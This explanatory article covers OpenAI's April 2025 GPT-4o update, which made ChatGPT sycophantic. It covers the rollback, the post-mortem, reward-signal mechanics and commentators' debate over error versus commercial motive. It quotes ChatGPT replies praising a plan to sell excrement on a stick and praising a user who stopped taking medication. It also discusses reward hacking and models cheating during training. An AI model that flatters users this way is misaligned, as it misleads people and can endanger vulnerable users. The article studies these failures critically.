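# How independent AI commentators interpreted the GPT-4o sycophancy episode

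## What happened in April 2025 and how OpenAI explained it

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It became a news story after OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Over the following weekend, users posted many examples of ChatGPT praising bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the new version on 28 April.

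About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI published two explanations within a week of the release, and outside commentators have disagreed since over whether the episode showed an error, a commercial motive or a structural flaw in training on user approval. GPT-4o is no longer available in ChatGPT, where OpenAI set its retirement for 13 February 2026.

### The release and the withdrawal

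Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of its two explanations, usually called the post-mortem. OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. That day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o just got an upgrade that everyone immediately hated* (2025) reproduced his post. In its release notes, OpenAI mentioned better timing in saving memories (facts about a user that ChatGPT keeps between conversations), stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds".

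Users found the changes obvious. One described on Reddit a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick". *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) reprinted ChatGPT's reply, which called the plan "absolutely brilliant" and "performance art disguised as a gag gift". The user said ChatGPT also recommended putting $30,000 into the business. VentureBeat (2025) collected other examples. In one, Josh Whiton, who describes himself as an AI philosopher, asked in deliberately misspelled English for an estimate of his IQ, and ChatGPT put it at 130 to 145.

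The replies about medication worried people more. The X account AISafetyMemes posted a prompt whose narrator had stopped taking medication and left their family, because they believed the family was making radio signals come through the walls. ChatGPT's reply praised the narrator for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". In a separate case, a user described telling ChatGPT that they had stopped their meds and gone through a spiritual awakening. CNN (2025) quoted the reply, which began "I am so proud of you." OpenAI declined to comment on that case to the BBC, Gerken reports in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*.

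Screenshots like these are weak evidence of how often the model behaved this way, because Whiton and AISafetyMemes were trying to provoke it and people share the worst replies they get. The screenshots do show what the model would do when a user invited it, and OpenAI did not dispute the general picture. In its post-mortem, the company described a model that went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

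On Sunday 27 April, Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" and said fixes would come that day and during the week. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions it places before every conversation, which users don't normally see. On Monday 28 April it began returning ChatGPT to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Altman posted on Tuesday that the rollback had reached all free users and that paying users would follow, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. OpenAI published its first explanation the same day and its post-mortem on Friday 2 May.

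Altman's complaint about "the last couple of updates" covered more than the version OpenAI withdrew. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reported that OpenAI replaced the April update, known internally as HH, with a late March version called GG. GG was also one of the versions Altman had complained about. According to the investigation, OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

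### The system prompt and the model

For several days, many people following the story believed that a badly worded system message had caused GPT-4o's sycophancy. The belief came from a post on X on 28 April by Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had now "found an antidote".

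Simon Willison, a software developer who writes a widely read blog on language models, then asked whether anyone had copies of the prompt from before and after the fix. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker who specialises in extracting models' hidden instructions, had both. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) sets them side by side. The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". The new one told it to "engage warmly yet honestly" and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

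In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, published in Fortune, Goldman (2025) reported the comparison as a possible cause but added that the trouble probably went deeper than a few words. Willison wrote on 30 April that he had decided to believe that deleting the "vibe" line was part of the fix, since OpenAI had not denied it. OpenAI later said that the line had not caused the problem, and Willison added a correction, noting that other observers had seen the same line in the prompt long before April. An instruction already present in earlier versions can't by itself explain a change that users noticed on one particular weekend.

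The model itself had changed. As Lambert (2025) pointed out in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, OpenAI had put new weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a model's answers) into ChatGPT. The Sunday prompt edit was a stopgap to make the model less flattering while OpenAI prepared the rollback, and McLaughlin promised only that GPT-4o "should be slightly better". Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behavior, told Reddit users after the rollback that system prompts are too blunt a tool to reliably control something like graceful disagreement, according to a second report by VentureBeat (2025). The confusion persisted three months later, when Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) repeated McLaughlin's remark about the system message without OpenAI's correction.

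### How OpenAI trains and checks a version of ChatGPT

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. This gives it most of its knowledge but doesn't teach it to respond like an assistant. OpenAI then uses supervised fine-tuning to train the model to imitate a broad set of good answers, some written by people and some by existing models.

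Reinforcement learning comes last. The model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer gets a score, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI uses several of these scores, or reward signals, at once. Some reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and another reflects whether users like it. When the scores represent human approval, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it trains the model to produce answers that people will probably rate highly.

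People can't rate every answer a model gives during training, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. Lambert explained that in the textbook version, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to predict which one they choose. ChatGPT users who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down instead rate a single answer without seeing an alternative. Lambert inferred that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict these ratings, though OpenAI has not confirmed the details.

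OpenAI scores answers partly against its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. The version that OpenAI (2025) published on 11 April, two weeks before the release, contains a rule headed "Don't be sycophantic". Under this rule, the facts in an answer to a factual question should not change with the user's phrasing or opinion. When a user asks for a critique, the model should be "a firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise".

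The examples under the rule are strict. In one, a user shares a haiku about eating McDonald's food in a hotel room, and OpenAI classes a friendly, fairly perceptive reply as a violation because it doesn't mention that the poem breaks the 5-7-5 syllable pattern. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI forbids even white lies that would make a user feel better. It also warned that its deployed models did not yet fully match the Spec.

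Before a release, OpenAI put each candidate version through four sorts of check, which it described in the post-mortem:

- Offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of prompts without live users. They covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness.
- Vibe checks, OpenAI's informal name for expert testers' hands-on judgement of how a model behaves. The testers knew the Model Spec well, but the check also relied on their taste.
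- Safety evaluations, which could block a launch. They dealt mostly with malicious users trying to cause direct harm, and also with answers on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI tested for hallucination and deception too, but mainly to track progress.
- A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new version while others keep the old one. OpenAI compared thumbs ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use.

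### What OpenAI said went wrong

OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. As a result, it said, the model's answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* did not explain which feedback was used at which point in training, or why OpenAI's tests had missed the effect.

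The post-mortem answered both questions in outline. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that its primary reward signal had kept sycophancy in check, and that the changes together had weakened that signal's influence. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new signal probably strengthened the shift toward sycophancy.

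A toy calculation shows how this can happen without anyone rewarding flattery on purpose. Suppose training maximises a weighted sum of two scores, $R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2$, where $r_1$ is the primary signal and $r_2$ the predicted thumbs rating. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the first and 0.5 on the second, and a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the frank answer wins by 0.77 to 0.54. With equal weights the flattering answer wins, 0.70 to 0.65. The primary signal still prefers frankness exactly as much as before; it just counts for less. (These numbers are invented. OpenAI has published neither its weights nor what its primary signal measures.)

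OpenAI was more careful about memory, saying it had seen stored information about a user make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. It called the whole diagnosis an "early assessment" and often qualified it with "may have" and "likely". Hill and Valentino-DeVries later described the same cause more bluntly, reporting that the teams that examined HH found training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

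None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. It was researching related issues, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the release process. The offline evaluations looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", a decision it later called "the wrong call".

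The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because its measures included thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had just used to train the model. A version that had learned to win approval would do well on the test whether or not its answers had improved.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries added details that OpenAI had left out. Engineers had built many candidate versions and used intelligence and safety scores to narrow them to a handful. In the A/B test, users preferred HH's answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user, and three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

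This seems to conflict with the post-mortem, in which OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing" and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The two accounts could both be true if the Slack discussion fell outside the formal test, and OpenAI did acknowledge having discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". But according to the employees, people inside the company named the exact problem before the launch, while the post-mortem gives the impression that they had only sensed something vague.

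### What OpenAI promised

On 29 April OpenAI said it would change its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, strengthen its guardrails for honesty, and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it used their feedback. It also planned to let users choose among several default personalities and to explore "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behavior.

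The commitments of 2 May dealt with the release process. OpenAI undertook to:

- add sycophancy evaluations to the checks before a launch;
- treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results are good;
- give vibe checks and other interactive testing more weight in the final decision;
- run an opt-in "alpha" phase for some releases, so that volunteers could comment first;
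- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
- announce even small updates to ChatGPT, with their known limitations.

The second of these would have mattered most in April, because it would have made the testers' unease grounds for stopping the release. OpenAI said it was becoming stricter because people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus of its safety work.

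Outsiders had few ways to check whether OpenAI kept its promises. Georgetown Law found that by the end of July 2025, the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification.

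## Training mistake or business choice: Lambert, Willison, Romero and Goedecke

Outsiders who tried to explain the April update relied mainly on OpenAI's two posts, a leaked pair of system prompts and what they already knew about the industry. Nathan Lambert knew more than most because he trains language models at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle. He published his essay on the episode in his newsletter, Interconnects, on 4 May 2025, two days after OpenAI's post-mortem.

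Lambert wrote that too many people were blaming malice for "what was a simple training (and evaluation, so, tooling) error". They included a surprising number of respected people in his own circles, who believed that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and backed down only because users complained.

### Lambert's reconstruction

Lambert inferred that OpenAI had trained a reward model on single thumbs ratings. He thought this was unusual but saw no reason it couldn't work. He worried more about the data. A thumbs-down is easy to interpret, because people press it when an answer annoys them. But he had long wondered who regularly presses thumbs-up, and he suspected that those clicks tend to reward engagement bait, mostly of a subtle kind.

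He also quoted OpenAI co-founder John Schulman's remark that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. A company can give hired raters other people's prompts, but a ChatGPT user who presses thumbs-up is always judging an answer to their own question, and often one about themselves.

OpenAI's explanation was that its changes had weakened the primary reward signal. Lambert added a claim about how reinforcement learning behaves: given several rewards, it climbs whichever is easiest to raise. In the weighted sum $R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2$, give the primary signal a weight of 0.8 and predicted thumbs 0.2. A small training step towards better reasoning raises $r_1$ by 0.01, because the model already reasons about as well as it can. A step of the same size towards warmer praise raises $r_2$ by 0.10. The first step adds 0.008 to the total and the second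 adds 0.020, so training moves towards praise even though thumbs carry only a fifth of the weight. (The numbers are again invented.)

Lambert's "always" is too strong, since if thumbs ratings had a weight of 0.05, the reasoning step would outweigh them. In *Lecture 9* of his 2026 course on RLHF, Lambert calls the same claim "my intuition", which is fairer. OpenAI has not published the training curves needed to test it.

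This failure is called over-optimization, which means training so hard on an imperfect measure that the score rises while the quality it stood for falls. It differs from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimized model does get better at winning approval, even on new prompts, but approval was the wrong thing to measure.

Lambert's lecture describes the standard experiment, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023). Asking people for ratings throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimized a language model against only the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score peaked and then fell, a decline that the training score alone would not have revealed.

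Lambert estimated that OpenAI's release checks produced on the order of hundreds of signals, and nearly all of them looked good. He thought AI researchers tend to trust a number over a tester's hunch because they build careers on raising benchmark scores. In his account, OpenAI had also made its training more complicated faster than it had built tests for the possible effects. ChatGPT's memory feature made testing harder still because it behaves differently for each user. To test it, OpenAI would have to invent users with histories, and no set of invented users could cover the real ones. Lambert found it "in some ways" impressive that such failures don't happen more often.

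### A simple error in an unsolved problem

In the same essay, Lambert wrote that RLHF "will never fully be solved", which does not fit well with the idea that the episode was a simple error. His textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls over-optimization "fundamental and unavoidable" because the reward is itself a learned model of what people like. A chess program can check whether it has won, but nobody has a function that returns the true quality of a conversation. The score will therefore always differ somewhat from what developers care about, and a strong enough optimizer will exploit the difference.

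Developers can still manage the gap by limiting how far training moves the model from its starting point, improving the data, and testing for the particular ways the gap tends to show. Lambert complains that OpenAI added a risky reward "without sufficient controls in place" and had no test for the most predictable side effect. So the April error was simple and avoidable, but the risk of similar errors is permanent. Anyone who accepts both claims should expect OpenAI to fix this fault and eventually ship a different one.

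Lambert also objected that OpenAI was tuning a single default model for hundreds of millions of people who wanted different things from it. He wondered whether the April update was a far better assistant for most purposes and hopeless only for personal reflection and debate. If so, average results across all users would have looked good while hiding serious harm to some of them. He suspected that people inside the leading laboratories missed the problem because they use clever prompts or special versions of the models, and rarely use the ChatGPT that everyone else gets.

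This part of the argument fits less well with the "simple error" explanation. Serving everyone one default is a product decision, and a company can keep making it for commercial reasons long after it has fixed its reward signals. Lambert treats it as a limitation of the industry's approach, without bad intent. He may well be right, but that means better tooling would not remove the whole problem.

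### Willison's personality bug

Simon Willison, a software developer, called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" in *7 posts tagged "sycophancy"*, the page of his blog that collects his notes on the subject. The second, the post-mortem, delighted him. He compared it to a well-written report on a service outage, with "an AI personality bug" as the incident. Engineers write such reports after a service fails to explain what broke and how they will prevent a repeat.

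Willison thought the "biggest miss" was that OpenAI had trusted automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. Lambert agreed, and quoted Jeff Bezos's rule that when the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right. They differed mainly in emphasis, with Willison focusing on the bad decision and Lambert explaining why researchers would find it natural.

The comparison with an outage is imperfect. A company's monitoring would show an outage as a failure, but OpenAI's A/B test looked like a success because users liked the new version. Whether the result counts as a bug therefore depends on what OpenAI wanted from the model. Its Model Spec explicitly forbids sycophancy, which is good evidence for Willison's reading, and Lambert credited the company with having written that rule before breaking it.

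Willison was also surprised that OpenAI seemed to be training on thumbs ratings in this way for the first time, since it had collected them for a couple of years. If he is right, the thumbs signal can't explain all of the flattery. Altman had complained about more than one update, and GG, the March version to which OpenAI returned, was released before the ratings were used this way.

In a talk on 13 June 2025, *The art of a good (reasoning) model*, Lambert (2025) traced sycophancy to a cause that predates the thumbs signal. His explanation was "Users like it!", and he described sycophancy as a "tiebreak" in human preference data, meaning that when two answers are about equally good, people tend to pick the more agreeable one. A reward model trained on ordinary paired comparisons will learn the same preference. On this account, the thumbs signal made an existing tendency much worse, so the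 "simple error" explains less of the episode.

### The case for a business motive

Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argued in *ChatGPT's Excessive Sycophancy Has Set Off Everyone's Alarm Bells* (2025) that OpenAI wanted to make the flattery less obvious and did not intend to give it up. He published the article on 29 April, before the post-mortem.

Romero starts from the claim that most people want "honesty-disguised adulation". They enjoy praise as long as they believe it's honest, but resent it once they see through it, because they realize the flatterer thinks they can't handle the truth. He argues that a smaller, more influential group wants an AI system to challenge its ideas, and that this group made most of the complaints in April.

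Romero argues that ChatGPT already had enormous reach, so OpenAI next needed users to keep coming back. Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, had shown how attached younger users could become to a chatbot. It faltered after bad press and after Google rehired its chief executive, Noam Shazeer. Romero believes OpenAI had been trying for months to capture the market Character.AI left open. He expected OpenAI to turn the flattery down for a while, offer a choice of personalities, and bring the flattery back in whatever form kept people subscribed.

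Romero's conclusion is milder than his rhetoric. He saw no intention to flatter in the old system prompt, and he conceded that the behaviour had emerged as "an inscrutable result of a combination of factors". He called the episode "partly intentional and partly not", arguing that OpenAI meant to please its users but did not know how to do it discreetly. Most of his evidence for intent is about incentives. It shows why OpenAI might have wanted a flattering model, but not that anyone there decided to build one.

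A day earlier, Sean Goedecke, a software engineer who blogs about AI, had published *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*. A dark pattern is an interface design that tricks people into doing something they would rather not do, such as keeping a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel. Goedecke counted constant praise as a dark pattern because it leads people to spend more time talking to the model. He worried about a cycle in which ChatGPT convinces someone that they are a genius, other people disagree, and the person goes back to ChatGPT for comfort.

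Readers objected that a dark pattern has to be intentional. Goedecke gave two replies. The first was that an accidental dark pattern is still a dark pattern, since a customer facing a broken "unsubscribe" button doesn't care whether the company broke it deliberately. This would justify the label whether or not the sycophancy was intentional. The second was that sycophancy is "largely deliberate, in service of maximizing benchmarks and user retention".

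The benchmarks he meant are "arenas", public sites where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. His point has some support. According to Latent Space's *Please stop forcing Clippy on those who want Anton*, the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o dated 26 March 2025 scored 1408 on the best-known arena, against 1285 for an earlier GPT-4o. On a standard Elo scale, a gap of 123 points means voters should choose the newer version with probability $1/(1+10^{-123/400})$, or about two times in three. We can't tell from such a score how much of the gap came from better answers and how much from nicer ones.

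The clearest case of deliberate tuning for voters involves Meta. Lambert recounts in his lecture that in April 2025 Meta advertised second place on the same arena for its Llama 4 Maverick model. It had entered a special chat version that wrote long, relentlessly enthusiastic answers full of emoji, and the model it released was later ranked far lower. For OpenAI, Goedecke offers only the inference that it faced the same competition.

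The post-mortem also cast doubt on part of Goedecke's historical account. He had written that training rewarded models for thumbs-up clicks from the beginning, but he later added a note saying that OpenAI had not previously used ChatGPT's thumbs data for reinforcement learning.

### What Parakhin was placed to know

Romero and Goedecke both relied on an X post by Mikhail Parakhin, who seemed to be speaking as an insider. He wrote that when "we were first shipping Memory", the plan was to let users see and edit the system's profiles of them. According to Parakhin, people turned out to be "ridiculously sensitive" and protested when told that they had narcissistic tendencies, so the team had to hide the profiles. "Hence this batch of the extreme sycophancy RLHF," he concluded.

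The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn’t handle the truth about themselves* collected Parakhin's other posts on the subject. He had argued with his team about hiding the profiles until they showed him his own, which "triggered me something awful". He added that a model trained to be sycophantic stays that way even when the user turns memory off, and that keeping a second, franker model would be too expensive.

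Goedecke called the remark "a shockingly upfront disclosure from an AI insider". Romero inferred from it that OpenAI had told the people who rate its answers to reinforce flattery. But Parakhin never worked on ChatGPT at OpenAI. He spent five years at Microsoft, where he led AI work and the teams behind the Bing search engine and the Edge browser, GeekWire reported. He left in 2024 and became chief technology officer of Shopify, an e-commerce company.

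Bing's chatbot ran on OpenAI's models, and Parakhin had worked closely with the company, so he was well placed to know how early users reacted to candid profiles and may have heard how OpenAI responded. But he had left Microsoft months before OpenAI trained the April update, and nothing in his posts shows that he had seen that work. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, said at the time that it was unclear how far he spoke for OpenAI. It took him to be describing an RLHF blunder, while Goedecke read the same words as an admission of policy.

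The remark also explains less than it seems to, because fear of insulting people is a reason to be tactful about a user's character but not to praise a plan to sell excrement on a stick. In its own account, OpenAI gave memory a minor role and did not mention hidden profiles or any training meant to make the model more flattering.

### Who chose the update

Lambert had talked to leading people who train model behaviour at several laboratories, and he reported that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". They were working on more immediate problems, mainly getting models to answer sensitive questions without refusing too much or too little. He also thought OpenAI's culture was geared more towards useful output than "engagement farming", which means designing a product to maximise the time people spend on it.

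This is better evidence than an argument from incentives, but it covers only the people he asked. Lambert came close to saying so himself in a later interview, ChinaTalk's *The AI Attention War*. In the conversation he repeated his account of the thumbs reward and the missing tests, and called the result "a form of over-optimization". The published summary suggests a reversal, because it mentions "why OpenAI is trending toward engagement farming and sycophancy", but those are the show's words.

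Lambert did concede that people should eventually examine whether the change had been "somewhat intentional", adding that "Sam Altman is still Sam Altman". The host, Jordan Schneider, read him his line about engagement farming and pointed out that Altman had just hired Fidji Simo, a former Facebook executive who had then run the delivery company Instacart. Lambert answered that researchers on model behaviour plainly didn't want sycophancy, but that many of them may not realise how far politically skilled leaders can steer them. He did not know who made the final decision at OpenAI, or whether leaders were asked to pick from several candidate versions by some set of criteria.

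Seven months after the update, Hill and Valentino-DeVries answered much of the question. They reported that OpenAI had chosen HH from several candidates, and that daily return visits were among the figures that favoured it. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT and oversaw the update, had previously worked at consumer software companies. In early 2023 he had OpenAI hire an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used the chatbot. He recalled that some colleagues objected, asking why it would matter "if people use the thing or not". By April 2025 the rate at which users came back daily or weekly had become an important measure.

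Lambert had been talking to people like the members of Model Behavior, the team that had objected to HH's tone. The reporting supports what he said of them, that they didn't want a model that flattered users. But they didn't have the final say, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that "performance metrics won out over vibes" when the decision was made.

None of the employees they interviewed is reported as saying that OpenAI set out to build a flattering model. OpenAI had begun work on sycophancy tests before the release, and on the Monday after it the ChatGPT teams met in a war room to find the cause. This fits Lambert's and Willison's accounts and counts against Goedecke's claim that the sycophancy was "largely deliberate". But OpenAI was choosing between versions of its model partly by whether people came back, which can produce a flattering model without anyone asking for one. Romero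 was close to the truth about what OpenAI valued, and he and Goedecke were right to suspect that ordinary users liked the update more than people on X did.

It is harder to say how much the return figures mattered. Users' stated preferences also favored HH, so it might have won without the return figures. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the reporters that the company watches whether users return because it shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That is reasonable to measure, but the figure includes people who return for praise as well as those who return for help.

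Later events don't settle the matter either. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less, and some users complained that they had lost a friend. A company intent on flattering its users is unlikely to have made that change. But in October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. The memo he linked to set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

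## Shear and Mowshowitz: flattery as a result of training on user approval

Emmett Shear thought OpenAI could have made a flattering model without anyone there wanting one. Shear, who co-founded the streaming site Twitch, was OpenAI's interim chief executive for 72 hours in November 2023, after the board fired Altman. On the first weekend after the April update, he complained on X that models had a mandate to be "a people pleaser at all costs". In a reply to another user, he called the flattery "the inevitable result of shaping LLM personalities using A/B tests and controls" and denied that the cause was OpenAI "being Bad and making a Mistake". VentureBeat collected these posts, along with one in which he said "exactly the same phenomenon" was occurring in Microsoft's Copilot.

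Shear had left OpenAI 17 months before the release, and the posts contain no evidence about how Microsoft trains Copilot. His argument is general, so its value depends on the mechanism he describes. If he is right, OpenAI could correct what Lambert called a "simple" error and run into the same problem again.

### How approval becomes flattery

Shear described the mechanism in a longer post. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reprinted it in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* (2025).

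Shear started with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. If $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, fine-tuning on an ideal answer $y^*$ adjusts the weights to raise $\log p(y^* \mid x)$. That quantity doesn't depend on why the answer was good, so the model may learn the manner of a good answer without the substance. Shear called this "cargo culting", after the Pacific islanders who built imitation airstrips in the hope that planes would land.

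Reinforcement learning trains the model to write answers with a higher expected reward, $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[r(x,y)]$. The danger is what Shear called "wire heading", finding a shortcut to the reward that bypasses what the developers wanted. Training favors honesty and the user's welfare only as far as $r$ measures them.

The source of $r$ therefore matters a great deal. Shear wrote that if it comes from mathematics problems, the model might find technically correct answers that don't hold up, and he saw no problem with that. If it comes from users, the easiest way to a high score may be to influence them through praise or agreement. Such a model, he wrote, "will TRY TO HACK OUR MINDS". The argument doesn't require the model to have any plan to influence people, because training strengthens whatever wording tended to earn a thumbs-up.

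Shear also doubted that developers could solve the problem by finding the right mixture of the two methods, because the right mixture depends on the context. Erring toward reinforcement learning is also worse than erring toward imitation, since too much reinforcement learning produces a model that exploits its reward, while slightly too much imitation only makes the model somewhat ineffective.

A/B tests don't adjust a model's weights, but they can shape its personality by helping a company choose which candidate to release. A company that repeatedly chooses this way is selecting for user approval. OpenAI said in its post-mortem that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. If the slightly more agreeable candidate wins each time, and later versions keep the training changes that helped it win, flattery can build up even when no one uses approval as a reward in training.

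Shear also complained that models "aren't allowed privacy to think unfiltered thoughts" and so can't work out how to be both honest and polite. GPT-4o wrote its answers directly, while OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3, first write a long train of thought, of which users see only a summary. A commenter on a later essay, *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, had switched to o3 and o4-mini-high and sometimes missed GPT-4o's "Great idea!" This fits Shear's suggestion, but OpenAI also trained the two kinds of model differently in other ways, so we can't tell whether privacy explains the difference.

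### What Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to change

Mowshowitz mostly agreed with Shear. He argued that thumbs ratings and A/B tests push sycophancy "up to an absurd level", and will cause similar trouble wherever the best outcome for the median user is far from the best outcome on average. Suppose 99 people in 100 enjoy a little praise, and the hundredth takes it as a reason to stop their medication. Judged by thumbs ratings, the praise would look like a big success, because each person gets one vote however much the answer helped or hurt them.

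Mowshowitz took OpenAI's remark about its weakened primary signal as a warning that adding a signal can upset a balance and undo earlier fixes, and that "problems don't stay solved". He also thought that a model rewarded often enough for flattery might develop a general drive to flatter that would be very hard to remove. Writing about models that cheat on their training tasks, he suggested that developers who find such a habit late have to return to a copy of the model saved before the habit formed. OpenAI went back only as far as the March version, which already flattered users.

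Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI had not promised to stop using binary feedback (thumbs-up or thumbs-down) as a reward and use it only to assess models. ChatGPT still occasionally asked him whether he liked its personality. Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, was glad that the company had published the post-mortem but warned that "including thumbs up data at all is risky". He didn't think anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

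Mowshowitz wanted companies to use thumbs ratings only for assessment, but by his own diagnosis this rule would not be enough. If A/B tests favour flattery, a company that follows it may still release the version that gets the most thumbs-up. His other proposal, a veto for expert testers, would help. If the testers collectively thought the model seemed off, the company would have to convince them before launching it. He accepted that OpenAI had granted a form of this veto when it promised to block launches based on qualitative evidence. A veto might not have stopped the April update, because OpenAI said that only some testers had felt something was off.

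Mowshowitz was "pretty stunned" that OpenAI had not previously treated such warnings as grounds for blocking a launch, and he called the failure "a five-alarm fire". He thought OpenAI tested only for particular faults, so a new test for sycophancy would not catch the next fault nobody had thought of. He wanted OpenAI to test for everything in the Model Spec and hold a "massive brainstorm session" about what else might go wrong soon.

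Mowshowitz also considered it good news that the mistakes were so large, because it meant OpenAI had not yet tried the easy fixes. He expected companies to have a strong commercial reason to correct these failures, since they make the product less useful. This last point is doubtful, because users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the April update, and Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025) quoted him as saying that OpenAI was "optimizing for engagement". Companies have much less commercial reason to remove flattery that people enjoy than flattery that annoys them.

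Mowshowitz didn't expect better procedures to be enough once AI systems become far more capable. He argued that a smarter model finds more ways to cheat, and that developers who give it enough tasks will almost certainly reward cheating somewhere. If each task has a probability $p$ of rewarding a form of cheating that the model can find, then the chance that at least one of $N$ independent tasks does so is $1-(1-p)^N$. With illustrative values of $p = 0.001$ and $N = 5{,}000$, that chance is more than 99%. Shear was relaxed about cheating in mathematics, but Mowshowitz expected a model rewarded for cheating in training to cheat in general.

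### Where the balance tips

Whether a company can safely use thumbs ratings at all depends partly on arithmetic. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. Let $w$ be the share of the weight that thumbs carry, with the primary signal carrying the rest:

$$R_{\text{honest}} = 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w = 0.8 - 0.3w$$

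$$R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.6(1-w) + 0.8w = 0.6 + 0.2w$$

The totals are equal when $w = 0.4$, so the flattering answer wins over the honest one only if thumbs ratings carry more than 40% of the weight. This supports those who call the April update an error, because a safe weighting exists and OpenAI could have looked for it.

More generally, if the primary signal prefers the honest answer by $a$ and thumbs prefer the flattering one by $b$, the balance tips at

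$$w^* = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

In the example, $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.3. If $a$ falls to 0.05, the tipping point drops to about 14%. If the primary signal rates the two answers equally, $a$ is zero, and any weight on thumbs favours flattery. The primary signal can draw on plenty of checkable content when a question is factual, but may have very little when a user asks whether to leave a partner. This variation supports Shear and Mowshowitz's argument, because a developer who sets one weighting for all prompts needs it to be safe for every one.

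The example also shows how a new signal can undo an old fix. When thumbs have 30% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.71 to 0.66. The company might then add a second measure of approval that scores the answers just as thumbs do, and give it 15% of the weight, taken from the primary signal. The flattering answer would then win by 0.69 to 0.665, even though the weight on thumbs is unchanged.

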